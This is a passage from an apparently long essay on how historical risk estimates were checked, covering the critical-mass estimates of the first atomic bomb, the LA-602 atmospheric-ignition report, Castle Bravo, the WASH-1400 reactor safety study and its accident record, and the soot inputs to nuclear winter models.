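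Frisch and Peierls's estimates made a bomb look fairly easy to make. They estimated that a plant with about 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 grams of 90% pure uranium-235 a day. At that rate, 600 grams would take six days, but 46 kilograms would take about fifteen months.

### What the cross-section does to the mass

In this model the critical radius is proportional to λ, which is inversely proportional to the cross-section σ, so the critical mass varies as 1/σ³. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Chadwick, 2021) gives the best modern value of σ as 1.2 barns. Correcting only the cross-section, from 10 barns to 1.2, would multiply the calculated mass by nearly 580, raising it from 600 grams to about 350 kilograms, more than seven times the actual critical mass.

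Frisch and Peierls had also made errors in the other direction, which raised their estimate of the critical mass. The most important was to assume "no appreciable scattering", when many neutrons bounce off nuclei without splitting them. Bouncing keeps a neutron inside the metal longer and gives it more chances to cause a fission, so a smaller sphere can sustain a chain reaction. Uranium metal is also denser than they assumed, at nearly 19 grams per cubic centimetre. Since the critical mass varies as 1/density², this brings the 350 kilograms down to about 220. Scattering accounts for most of the remaining difference, and a neutron count slightly above 2.3 also contributes.

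Physicists who have re-examined the memorandum disagree about how reasonable it was for Frisch and Peierls to assume a fission cross-section of 10 barns. Mark Chadwick suspects that a Paris experiment influenced them by finding 10 to 11 barns for natural uranium. That figure covered every kind of collision, including the scattering that they ignored. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, argues that their choice was not unreasonable at the time. But according to *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026), the assumed value was twenty times the one already known.

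The known value came from Merle Tuve of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, who in 1939 bombarded natural uranium with neutrons too slow to split much uranium-238. Nearly all the fissions must have come from the rare uranium-235, and correcting for its rarity gives a cross-section of about 0.4 barns. Frisch and Peierls seem to have missed this measurement, although they knew the paper in which it appeared, Niels Bohr and John Wheeler's theory of fission. With 0.4 barns, their formula gives a critical mass of about nine tonnes, and a memorandum reporting that figure would probably have gone no further.

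### Measuring the pieces

The memorandum reached the British government, which set up a committee to investigate. Its members included James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron. He knew that the memorandum's figure of 10 barns was far above Tuve's value, but he suspected that Tuve's value was too low. A uranium nucleus has a geometrical area of about 1.7 barns, and he remembered that Bohr expected the fission cross-section to be no larger. In the memorandum's formula, cross-sections of 0.4 to 1.7 barns give critical masses from nine tonnes down to 120 kilograms. More theory was unlikely to narrow this range, so in 1940 and 1941 Chadwick had the cross-sections measured with the cyclotron at Liverpool, where Frisch joined him.

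The committee concluded in 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible. That October, James Chadwick told American visitors that, with pure uranium-235, there was a 99% chance of producing an explosive reaction. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) dates a more accurate American measurement, and a new prediction of the critical mass, to 1942. In a letter that year, Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, put the cross-section at 2 barns, give or take 0.5.

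| Fission cross-section | Basis | Critical mass by the 1940 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 barns | Tuve's data, 1939 | about 9 tonnes |
| 1.2 barns | modern value | about 350 kg |
| 1.7 barns | size of the nucleus | about 120 kg |
| 2 barns | Oppenheimer's estimate, 1942 | 75 kg |
| 10 barns | the memorandum, 1940 | 0.6 kg |

Oppenheimer's margin of 0.5 barns either way still allows a nearly fivefold range of masses in this formula, though a formula that includes scattering is less sensitive to the fission cross-section. Los Alamos opened in 1943, and its physicists reassembled four university accelerators there to measure cross-sections and neutron counts on very small samples. According to Mark Chadwick, uncertainties that had often exceeded 25 to 50% at the start of the project were often below 5 to 10% by 1945. The laboratory had almost no enriched uranium for most of this time. The first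 metal spheres arrived in October 1944 and the larger ones in April 1945, so physicists did most of the design work from link tests, without having assembled a critical mass.

The critical masses that Los Alamos first calculated were close to the final ones by luck, because the early cross-sections were too high, the early neutron counts were too low, and the errors cancelled. Oreskes and colleagues warned that such errors often go undetected, but the physicists detected these because they were measuring each input separately. Their estimates of the critical mass rose and fell as the measurements came in, and their mood changed with the estimates, since every increase meant more material to produce.

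The bomb's designers trusted their calculations enough to forgo a test explosion of the uranium bomb before it was dropped on Hiroshima. The Trinity test of July 1945 used a different design, in which explosives compressed a plutonium core. Tests of individual links in the calculation could support this confidence because all uranium-235 nuclei are alike, so a cross-section measured on a speck of metal also holds for the kilograms in a bomb. A hunting rate measured on moa in New Zealand doesn't carry over to mammoths in the same way.

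### Whether the air would burn

The same physicists had to consider whether the bomb might destroy everything. In an interview in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the physicist Hans Bethe recalled a small meeting in Berkeley in 1942 at which Edward Teller asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air. If the bomb's heat made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the energy released might heat more air and spread the reaction around the planet. Oppenheimer took the concern to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did the calculations and found the reaction incredibly unlikely.

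Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote the detailed version in 1946 as Los Alamos report LA-602. The report came a year after Trinity, so it was not a forecast of the test, although Bethe maintained that the physicists had settled the question beforehand.

The calculation compares two rates. Hot nitrogen gains energy when its nuclei fuse, up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) each time. It loses energy because fast electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and the X-rays escape through the transparent air. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses, so the three physicists worked out

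safety factor = energy lost per second / energy gained per second

for a range of temperatures. As Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain, nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei energetic enough to touch would fuse, which gives a cross-section of about 2 barns, and that every fusion would release the full 17.7 MeV.

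Even so, the losses always exceeded the gains. They were far larger at lower temperatures, but the safety factor, the ratio of losses to gains, fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or more than a hundred billion degrees. At that temperature, a fusion rate 60% higher than assumed would have made the gains equal the losses. But the assumed rate was already exaggerated, and only a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres could have made enough air that hot. In such a large volume, the X-rays would also collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy.

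Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They still allowed for a distant possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way. They wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of satisfactory experiments behind it "makes further work on the subject highly desirable".

Some of that work followed in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure fusion between nitrogen nuclei and between oxygen nuclei. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who used it, later said that for security reasons nobody had told them directly why the data were wanted. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. The energy gain is proportional to the fusion cross-section, so a cross-section half the assumed value would double the safety factor. Wiescher and Langanke add that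 a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, while the safety margin was thinnest at a temperature tens of thousands of times higher.

The Oak Ridge physicists replaced an assumed cross-section with a measured one, as James Chadwick had done at Liverpool. Both assumed values turned out to be too high. The overestimate in 1940 made the bomb look much easier to build than it was, while the one in LA-602 was deliberate and meant a better measurement was likely to make the conclusion safer.

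Bethe objected to assigning a probability to ignition. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after calculating the risk. Horgan gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, while another account gives it as three in a million. Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", he wrote in a letter quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

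### The reaction left off the list

Bethe was right that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but other bomb physicists have made confident predictions that were wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear device called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. Its designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

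The fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers had counted on lithium-6 and treated lithium-7 as inert, but in the explosion fast neutrons broke up the lithium-7 too, which made more fuel for fusion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) attributes most of the energy to this neglected reaction and uses Bravo as a case in which a model failed although its designers understood the underlying theory.

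Bravo's yield was between about two and four times the prediction, a bigger error than the factor of 1.6 in LA-602. The comparison is a little unfair, since Bravo's designers were aiming for accuracy and LA-602 was meant to exaggerate. But exaggerating the reactions on a list doesn't protect against a missing one. Likewise, measuring lithium-6 more precisely wouldn't have prevented the error in Bravo's prediction. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did consider other reactions, including those with hydrogen in steam thrown up from the sea, and in their closing remark about a less simple kind of burning, they admitted that the list might still be incomplete.

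Ord and colleagues propose a way to include this doubt in the estimate. Let X be the catastrophe, and A the statement that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X given A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The possibility that the argument is sound then contributes about one in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. If the report had put the risk at 10%, the same correction would barely change the estimate.

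Bethe's claim that ignition was "simply impossible" makes P(X given A) zero. Only the second term remains, so with the same illustrative figures the risk of ignition would still have been one in a million.

One in a thousand is probably too low an estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The flaw can be in the arithmetic, in the model, as with Bravo, or in the underlying theory. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat loss that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay supplies more heat.

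The probability of catastrophe if the argument fails is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is. In most of the ways LA-602 could have been wrong, the air still would not have ignited. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the second term shrinks to one in a trillion and no longer matters. The formula gives good reason to distrust very small reported risks, but it can't produce a better estimate without this probability, which nobody knows how to measure.

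A second argument helps if it doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Separate considerations count against ignition of the atmosphere, including the heat lost through X-rays and the volume of air a bomb would have to heat. But they aren't fully independent, because the same few physicists thought of them while working from the same list of reactions.

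### Alive to report the result

Countries have since carried out some 2,000 nuclear tests without igniting the atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke treat the Soviet Union's 50-megaton explosion of 1961 as experimental evidence that the conditions for ignition had not been reached. A physicist interviewed for Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* said that the early testers did not know how reliable their models were, but that in hindsight the models were pretty good. It is difficult to use the tests' outcome as evidence for the models, however, because nobody would have survived to report an ignition.

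The same problem came up with the particle collider at Brookhaven, on Long Island. Some people feared that it would create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole planet into more of itself. One reassurance was that cosmic rays had long been causing similar collisions in nature without destroying the Earth. As Ord and colleagues recount, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that the Earth's survival is not enough to show that such collisions are safe, since every observer lives on a planet that has survived so far. By then the collider had been running for five years with this gap in its safety argument. Tegmark and Bostrom closed the gap with a model of when planets form, and put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

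The "anthropic shadow" is the effect of this selection bias on the historical record. On the strict reading, survival is no evidence about the danger, but critics think this throws away real information. Suppose a thousand Earths each test the same kind of device, which is either harmless or destroys half of them. A person alive before the test was certain to survive a harmless device but had only an even chance of surviving a dangerous one, so the critics say that survival favours "harmless" by 2 to 1. Similarly, a prisoner who survives a firing squad of expert marksmen has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could never have observed the alternative. The two sides disagree about whether it should count against a hypothesis that fewer observers would survive if it were true.

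The critics seem to have the better case about a bomb test, because the physicists could have written down their odds beforehand. It is less clear whether the critics are right about an ancient asteroid impact that would have prevented humans from evolving, since nobody was there to make a prediction.

The dispute makes almost no practical difference for ignition of the air. If ignition is impossible under one model and has three chances in a million under another, surviving Trinity favours the first by a ratio of 1.000003, even on the critics' reading. Surviving 2,000 tests at that risk per test raises the ratio to about 1.006. The Oak Ridge measurements are much better evidence. They could have come out either way without harming the people who made them, so there is no selection effect.

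### Seven thousand years in one step

Extrapolating from the history of explosives would not have predicted the atomic bomb. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) points out that in 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as effective as TNT for its weight. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 five million times. *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, a study by AI Impacts, a research group that looks for sudden jumps in technology, estimates that the first of these leaps would have taken about 7,000 years at the slow exponential rate of progress since gunpowder. The estimate is still more than 3,000 years with a straight-line trend or with gunpowder left out.

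AI Impacts attributes the jump to the difference between chemical and nuclear energy, rather than to the chain reaction itself. Frisch and Peierls had the information they needed to predict it. A molecule of TNT weighs about as much as a uranium-235 nucleus and releases roughly ten electronvolts when it explodes, while a fission releases 200 million, according to their memorandum. The same weight of material therefore releases about 20 million times as much energy, which anyone could have calculated by looking at nuclei instead of past explosives.

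The jump is less obvious by other measures. Commenters on the forum post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* dispute that it gave the United States a matching military advantage, since the country had few bombs in the late 1940s and slow aircraft to carry them. AI Impacts also found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500, while the same explosive power from an early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 with the cost of the Manhattan Project included. The TNT price leaves out the casing and other weapon parts, so the bomb may have compared somewhat better, but it was nowhere near thousands of years ahead on cost.

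## Reactor meltdowns: a predicted frequency and fifty years of operation

The designers of the atomic bomb could check their work with a single explosion, but engineers needed far more data to learn how often a nuclear power station would have a disastrous accident. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a sudden loss of cooling water could kill 3,400 people if the emergency cooling and the containment building also failed. After polling experts, the US Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of the probability.

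Eighteen years later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a calculated figure in its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the three-year project. His team put the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel gets so hot that it liquefies, at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The team thought a core melt was the only way for a reactor to release a large amount of radioactivity.

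American commercial reactors of the kind the team studied had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without melting any fuel. That record was almost no help in estimating the meltdown rate, since it favoured one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years over one per 1,000 by a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. The team therefore had to calculate the rate by combining other estimates.

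### Trees of things that can fail

Rasmussen's team used diagrams called event trees, which start with something going wrong and follow the possible consequences, and fault trees, which start with a failure and trace its possible causes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cooling pipe leaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and that the plant has two emergency pumps, either of which can keep the core covered with water. The event tree begins with the leak and has two branches. If the emergency cooling works, the core survives, and if it fails, the core melts. To find the probability of the second branch, the engineer draws a fault tree for "emergency cooling fails", which requires both pumps to fail. Maintenance records show that each pump fails to start one time in 100, so both fail one time in 10,000. Multiplying by the frequency of leaks gives one core melt in ten million reactor-years.

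This method estimates the frequency of meltdowns with a branching chain of probabilities. Its advantage over most such chains is that many of the inputs come from counting broken pumps and valves. It can produce an estimate even if nobody has seen the whole cooling system fail, let alone a core melt.

The weak point is the multiplication, which assumes that the pumps fail independently. Suppose instead that one pump failure in ten has a cause that also stops the other pump, such as a flooded room or a mechanic who left both valves shut. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Both pumps would then fail about once in 1,000 attempts to start them, and core melts would be eleven times as frequent. Adding a third pump would help little, because a flood would stop that one too.

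Rasmussen's team knew about the problem but had trouble quantifying it. In 1977 the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) singled out a calculation of the chance that three neighbouring control rods all fail to slide into the core, where they stop the chain reaction. If one rod fails one time in 10,000 and the failures are independent, the chance is one in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred affects all three rods, it is one in a million. Rasmussen's team used the geometric mean of these two figures, which is one in a billion.

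The reviewers wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the same two figures is about one in two million, 500 times the study's answer, and there is no engineering reason to prefer one average to the other. The reviewers would have preferred upper and lower bounds to a single number.

The shutdown system as a whole had at least some operating history. A test at a German reactor of American design had found the system out of order, the only such case in 659 reactor-years. The reviewers used this record to estimate that the system would fail about 6 times in every 100,000 times it was needed, four to five times as often as Rasmussen's team had calculated. This comparison is a link test, though a single failure is weak evidence.

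### A factor of five

Lewis and his colleagues could not tell whether the estimate of one in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were sure that its uncertainty was "greatly understated". Rasmussen's team had allowed for a factor-of-5 error either way, which gives a range from one melt in 4,000 reactor-years to one in 100,000. The reviewers thought 5 was too small, though they had no better figure. Rasmussen's team had analysed only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. It had also derived probability distributions from only a few data points.

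The calculation also had errors in the other direction, such as giving staff little credit for their ability to improvise during an accident. The reviewers endorsed the method and wanted the NRC to use it more. Lewis answered "That's exactly right" when an interviewer on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* asked whether the findings might be right with no way of measuring whether they were.

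What troubled some of the reviewers most was that the list of accidents might be incomplete. Rasmussen's team conceded that it could not prove it had considered every sequence, and a later history by the NRC calls finding them all "a tall order for an accident that had never happened before". (The method assumes that engineers can specify the ways of failing in advance, which is why Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, think it needs significant adaptation before anyone applies it to AI.)

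A reader of the study would not have concluded that fire was an important cause of accidents, although a fire had endangered a reactor seven months before the final report. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to some cables while checking for air leaks with a candle. The fire disabled safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. After five and a half hours, operators had lost control of all eleven pressure relief valves, and the only water still reaching the core came from a small pump meant for another purpose. They repaired the valves in time.

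Rasmussen's team added an appendix estimating a one in 300 chance that such a fire would lead to a meltdown. Part of that calculation treated the time when the last four valves failed as random, although they failed because their shared tank of compressed air ran out. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a tank of petrol has about a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

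The reviewers disagreed about how much the missing sequences might add. Some thought they would add a small multiple of the original estimate at most. The physicist Frank von Hippel doubted that this method could show, with high confidence, that the risk was far below what experience had already ruled out. The electricity industry's researchers were more optimistic, arguing in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the true rate was probably lower than the study's figure and could not be as much as four times it.

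### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, six months after the review, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open, but an indicator light led the operators to believe it had closed. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators turned them down because they believed, from an instrument reading, that the system held too much water. In fact, the water that cooled the core was escaping through the stuck valve.

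Rasmussen's team had warned about this kind of accident. They had found that routine disturbances, small leaks and human error contributed a good deal to the risk, at a time when regulators were more worried about the sudden rupture of a very large pipe. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC paid too little attention to this finding in its research and rules. So the trees had been useful for ranking dangers, which doesn't require the absolute numbers to be right.

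The operators' behaviour was harder to fit into a tree. An analyst can fairly easily include a person who forgets to start a pump, but these operators turned down equipment that was working, for reasons that made sense to them at the time. To include that, an analyst would have needed to imagine their mistaken picture of the reactor. The reviewers had warned that staff could make an accident much worse "in ways that are intrinsically hard to analyze".

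Rasmussen's team was too pessimistic about what happens after reactor fuel melts. They expected the molten fuel to melt through the concrete floor, but at Three Mile Island it stayed inside the steel vessel, and little radioactivity escaped.

The accident also seemed to count against the estimate of one in 20,000. By the reviewers' count, large American reactors had accumulated only about 300 reactor-years. The chance of a melt in so short a time is 1.5% at the study's rate and 26% at a rate of one in 1,000, which makes the accident about 17 times as probable at the higher rate. The longer record favours the study's rate. American plants have now run for very roughly 5,000 reactor-years without another core melt, and one melt in 5,000 reactor-years is nearly six times as probable at the study's rate as at one in 1,000. Changes made to the plants after the accident must explain part of this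 record.

### One event or three

The worldwide record provides a larger sample. Power reactors have accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the study's rate implies about one core melt. There have been three well-known accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

If melts happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is m, the probability of exactly k melts is

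P(k) = mᵏ × e⁻ᵐ / k!

With m equal to 1, the probability of three or more accidents is about 8%, which is only weak evidence against the estimate. But three reactors melted down at Fukushima, which brings the number of melted cores to five, and the probability of five or more is about 0.4%.

| What to count | Reactor-years (rough) | Expected | Observed | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
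| Accidents, worldwide | 20,000 | 1 | 3 | 8% |
| Melted cores, worldwide | 20,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.4% |
| Accidents, reactor types in the study | 15,000 | 0.75 | 2 | 17% |
| Melted cores, reactor types in the study | 15,000 | 0.75 | 4 | 0.7% |
| Accidents, United States | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 22% |

It seems fair to leave out Chernobyl when judging the study, because Rasmussen's team considered only the two types of water-cooled reactor then in use in the United States. The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl used graphite to slow its neutrons, its power could surge when the cooling water boiled, and it had no containment building of the American kind. An estimate of the risk from the world's reactors should include Chernobyl. As the table shows, leaving it out makes much less difference than how Fukushima is counted.

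Fukushima can't be excluded on these grounds, because its reactors were boiling-water reactors of American design. An earthquake cut off the outside power, and then a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. Three cores melted within days in a common-cause failure that affected the whole site. Lewis and colleagues had listed tsunamis among the few events that could disable many systems at once, and they had not been convinced by the study's conclusion that earthquakes added a negligible amount to the risk.

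Three cores melted at Fukushima in a single accident. This doesn't change the expected number of melted cores in 20,000 reactor-years, which is one, because the study's rate is per reactor. But it does affect the 0.4%, because the Poisson formula treats the three meltdowns as independent, which repeats the mistake about the two pumps. Suppose that a quarter of all accidents melt three cores and the rest melt one, with the average still one core per 20,000 reactor-years. The chance of five or more melted cores is then about 2.5%, which is still uncomfortably low for the study but six times the Poisson figure.

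The study gave a median of one in 20,000 and an upper limit of one in 4,000. The upper limit implies five melted cores in 20,000 reactor-years, which is the number observed. If we treat the true rate as uncertain, using a log-normal distribution with 90% of it within a factor of 5 of the median, the chance of three or more accidents rises from 8% to about 21%, and the chance of five or more independent melts rises from 0.4% to about 8%. The worldwide record therefore suggests that the central estimate was too low, by a factor of perhaps three to five, but it doesn't refute the study as a whole. That is a respectable result for an accident that no large commercial reactor had suffered. The industry's researchers, who allowed for an error of less than a factor of 4, did worse if we count the cores separately.

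Rasmussen's team would have objected to this test. They warned against multiplying their figure by the number of reactors in 2000, because they expected later reactors to be safer. If later reactors were safer, the expected number of meltdowns by now is less than one, and the record looks worse for the team. The study also changed the risk it estimated, because it identified a faulty valve arrangement as the largest source of risk in one type of reactor, and the affected plants had dealt with it by 1978.

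When the NRC later recalculated the risk for five American plants, its staff included failures that engineers had hardly recognised in 1975, such as leaking seals on the coolant pumps. The staff also advised caution about any estimate below one in 100,000 per reactor-year.

### Learning from accidents that stop halfway

Waiting for meltdowns is a slow and harmful way to test a model. Lewis and colleagues saw that partial failures offer a better test. Suppose an accident requires three independent failures, each with a chance of one in 100. All three coincide once in a million trials, but the first two coincide once in 10,000, so that pair should occur about a hundred times for every complete accident. A common-cause failure can produce an accident without these warnings, because it causes all three failures at once.

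Three Mile Island had such a warning. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time.

The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979. The Lewis review had recommended it, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The programme's analysts enter the equipment failures from a real incident into a model of the plant, then calculate the probability that the other failures needed for core damage would also have occurred. An incident is a precursor if this probability, or the increase in it, is at least one in a million (Reyes, *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*).

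Most incidents fall well short of that. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 165 reports from plant operators in 2024. Analysts screened out 141 and examined the other 24 as potential precursors. An earlier NRC report found 138 precursors in a decade. The last "significant" precursor in that report, meaning one with at least a one in 1,000 probability of core damage, was in 2002, again at Davis-Besse, where acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

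Modellers can check their trees against these counts every year. A tree that predicts far fewer stuck valves or power failures than plants report is wrong about those steps. The counts are less informative about the last step, from incident to core damage, because analysts estimate its probability with the same kind of tree. A sequence that nobody thought of will therefore be missing from the precursor analysis too.

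Deciding what counts as a near miss also takes care. Lewis and colleagues contrasted a meteorite that lands a hundred yards away with a car that passes five feet away on a two-way street. The meteorite is a near miss, because where it falls is a matter of chance. Hundreds of cars pass that close every day, and judging how near they came to a collision requires knowing what makes drivers cross the centre line. A reactor incident that stopped because a trained crew did its job may be more like the car.

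### What statisticians make of the record

Other researchers have worked from the accidents alone, without the trees. In *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, the economists Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014) rejected a constant Poisson rate because successive years are not independent. In their model, which gives more weight to recent years, Fukushima raised the expected risk of a core melt in the following year by a factor of ten. Estimates from this kind of model jump after any accident and then drift down. The jump after Fukushima mostly reflects the uncertainty of estimating risk from a handful of accidents, since the world's other reactors did not become ten times as dangerous in March 2011.

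Because there have been few meltdowns, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, counted every nuclear accident that cost more than $20 million, which gave them well over a hundred events. The frequency of such accidents fell after Chernobyl, to about three per 1,000 reactor-years. But Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events in the data combined, and Wheatley and his colleagues estimated an even chance of an accident as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 to 20 years.

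The larger sample improves estimates of how often things go wrong, but it helps much less with estimates for disasters, which still rely on two events. Cost is also an awkward measure because it depends on how many people a government evacuates and how long it keeps other reactors shut. The three researchers acknowledged that they could not yet measure the effect of the safety improvements made after Fukushima, which would lower their forecast.

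All of these methods depend on having many reactors. About 15,000 reactor-years without a meltdown would favour a rate of one per 20,000 reactor-years over one per 4,000 by 20 to 1. The world's 400 or so reactors can accumulate that much operation in less than four decades. A single civilisation facing a transition that can happen only once would need 15,000 years to collect the same evidence.

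## Nuclear winter: testing a chain on smaller fires

In the nuclear winter scenario, cities burn in a nuclear war, their smoke rises above the rain clouds and blocks sunlight for months or years, and the cold ruins harvests far from the fighting. The world's power reactors have run long enough to test a predicted frequency of meltdowns, but the only nuclear attacks so far, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, were much too small to test this scenario.

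But parts of the sequence happen without a nuclear war. Cities have burned in bombing raids, smoke from forest fires has reached the stratosphere (the dry, stable layer of air that begins 7 to 18 km up), and volcanoes have cooled the planet. In a 1985 study, the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, admitted that these situations were "inevitably very different" from a nuclear war, but there was nothing better to observe.

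### From 5,000 megatons to a hundred small bombs

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the first full model in 1983. In their main case, a war of 5,000 megatons, 12,000 km² of city centres burned completely, along with half the combustible material in 230,000 km² of suburbs and a great deal of forest. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the modelled fires released about 225 million tonnes of smoke, including about 70 million tonnes of black carbon, the sooty part that absorbs sunlight best. Turco and his colleagues treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no oceans to keep the land warm. In many of their simulated wars, land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25 °C. Other groups soon added winds and oceans and got milder cooling.

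Later models covered much smaller wars. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock and colleagues, 2007) simulated a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-size bombs, less than 0.03% of the explosive power in the world's arsenals. The simulation started with five million tonnes of black carbon high in the atmosphere, and the Earth's surface cooled by about 1.25 °C on average for several years. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills and colleagues, 2014) used a more detailed model of the same war. The soot had an e-folding time of 8.7 years, meaning 37% of it was still in the stratosphere after that long. Earlier models had given 4 to 6.5 years. In the new model, ozone over populated areas also fell by 20 to 50%.

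In the 1983 model, only about 3.5 million tonnes of black carbon from burning cities reached the stratosphere. The later models put more soot there from a war with 1.5 megatons of bombs than the first did from a war with 5,000 megatons, because their soot rises higher. Turco and his colleagues left most of the smoke in the lower atmosphere, where rain removes particles within days or weeks. In the later models, soot near the top of the lower atmosphere absorbs sunlight, warms the surrounding air and rises with it. This process, called self-lofting, carries the soot far above any rain.

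Only a few of the inputs to these models are measurements.

| Step | Main input | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| War | number of bombs, choice of targets | assumed |
| Cities burn | fuel per square metre, share that burns | fuel surveyed in some cities; share burned mostly assumed |
| Fires make soot | soot per kilogram of fuel | measured in forest fires and small building fires; assumed for a burning city |
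| Soot rises | height of the smoke | simulated in some studies, assumed in many |
| Soot stays up | lifetime in the stratosphere | simulated; partly checked on volcanoes and wildfires |
| Sunlight falls, surface cools | optical properties of the smoke, response of the climate | simulated; partly checked on volcanoes |
| Harvests fail | crop yields, trade, rationing | yields simulated; people's behaviour assumed |

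The 2025 report contains no modelling of its own. It concludes that scientists understand the climate fairly well, but the fires and human behaviour much less well (National Academies). Each step takes its input from the one before, so a good climate model can't correct a bad estimate of the soot.

### How much soot a city makes

Everybody in this field estimates the soot in more or less the same way:

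soot = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of fuel burned × soot per kilogram burned

Hiroshima's firestorm, a fire so intense that it sucked in air from all sides, covered about 12 km², so a hundred such fires would cover 1,200 km². Producing five million tonnes of soot from that area would take about 210 kg of fuel per square metre, if all the fuel burned and 2% of its weight became soot. Toon and his colleagues assumed 11 tonnes of fuel for each inhabitant. At that rate, a district with 19,000 people per square kilometre would hold enough.

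Surveys mostly find less. The National Academies cite an average of 14 to 21 kg per square metre for American cities. One estimate for wartime Hiroshima is 39, and estimates for Hamburg, where incendiary bombs started a firestorm in 1943, run from 146 to 195. Fuel per person isn't constant either, and in Washington, D.C. it varies from about 3 to 38 tonnes between types of district. More to the point, a survey of 35 residential buildings in the Indian city of Kanpur found an average of 30 kg per square metre of floor, and one of offices in Islamabad found 32. At 30 kg per floor, reaching 210 kg would take seven storeys on every square metre of ground, streets included. (This leaves out vehicles, fuel depots and anything else outdoors, and storerooms hold much more than the average.)

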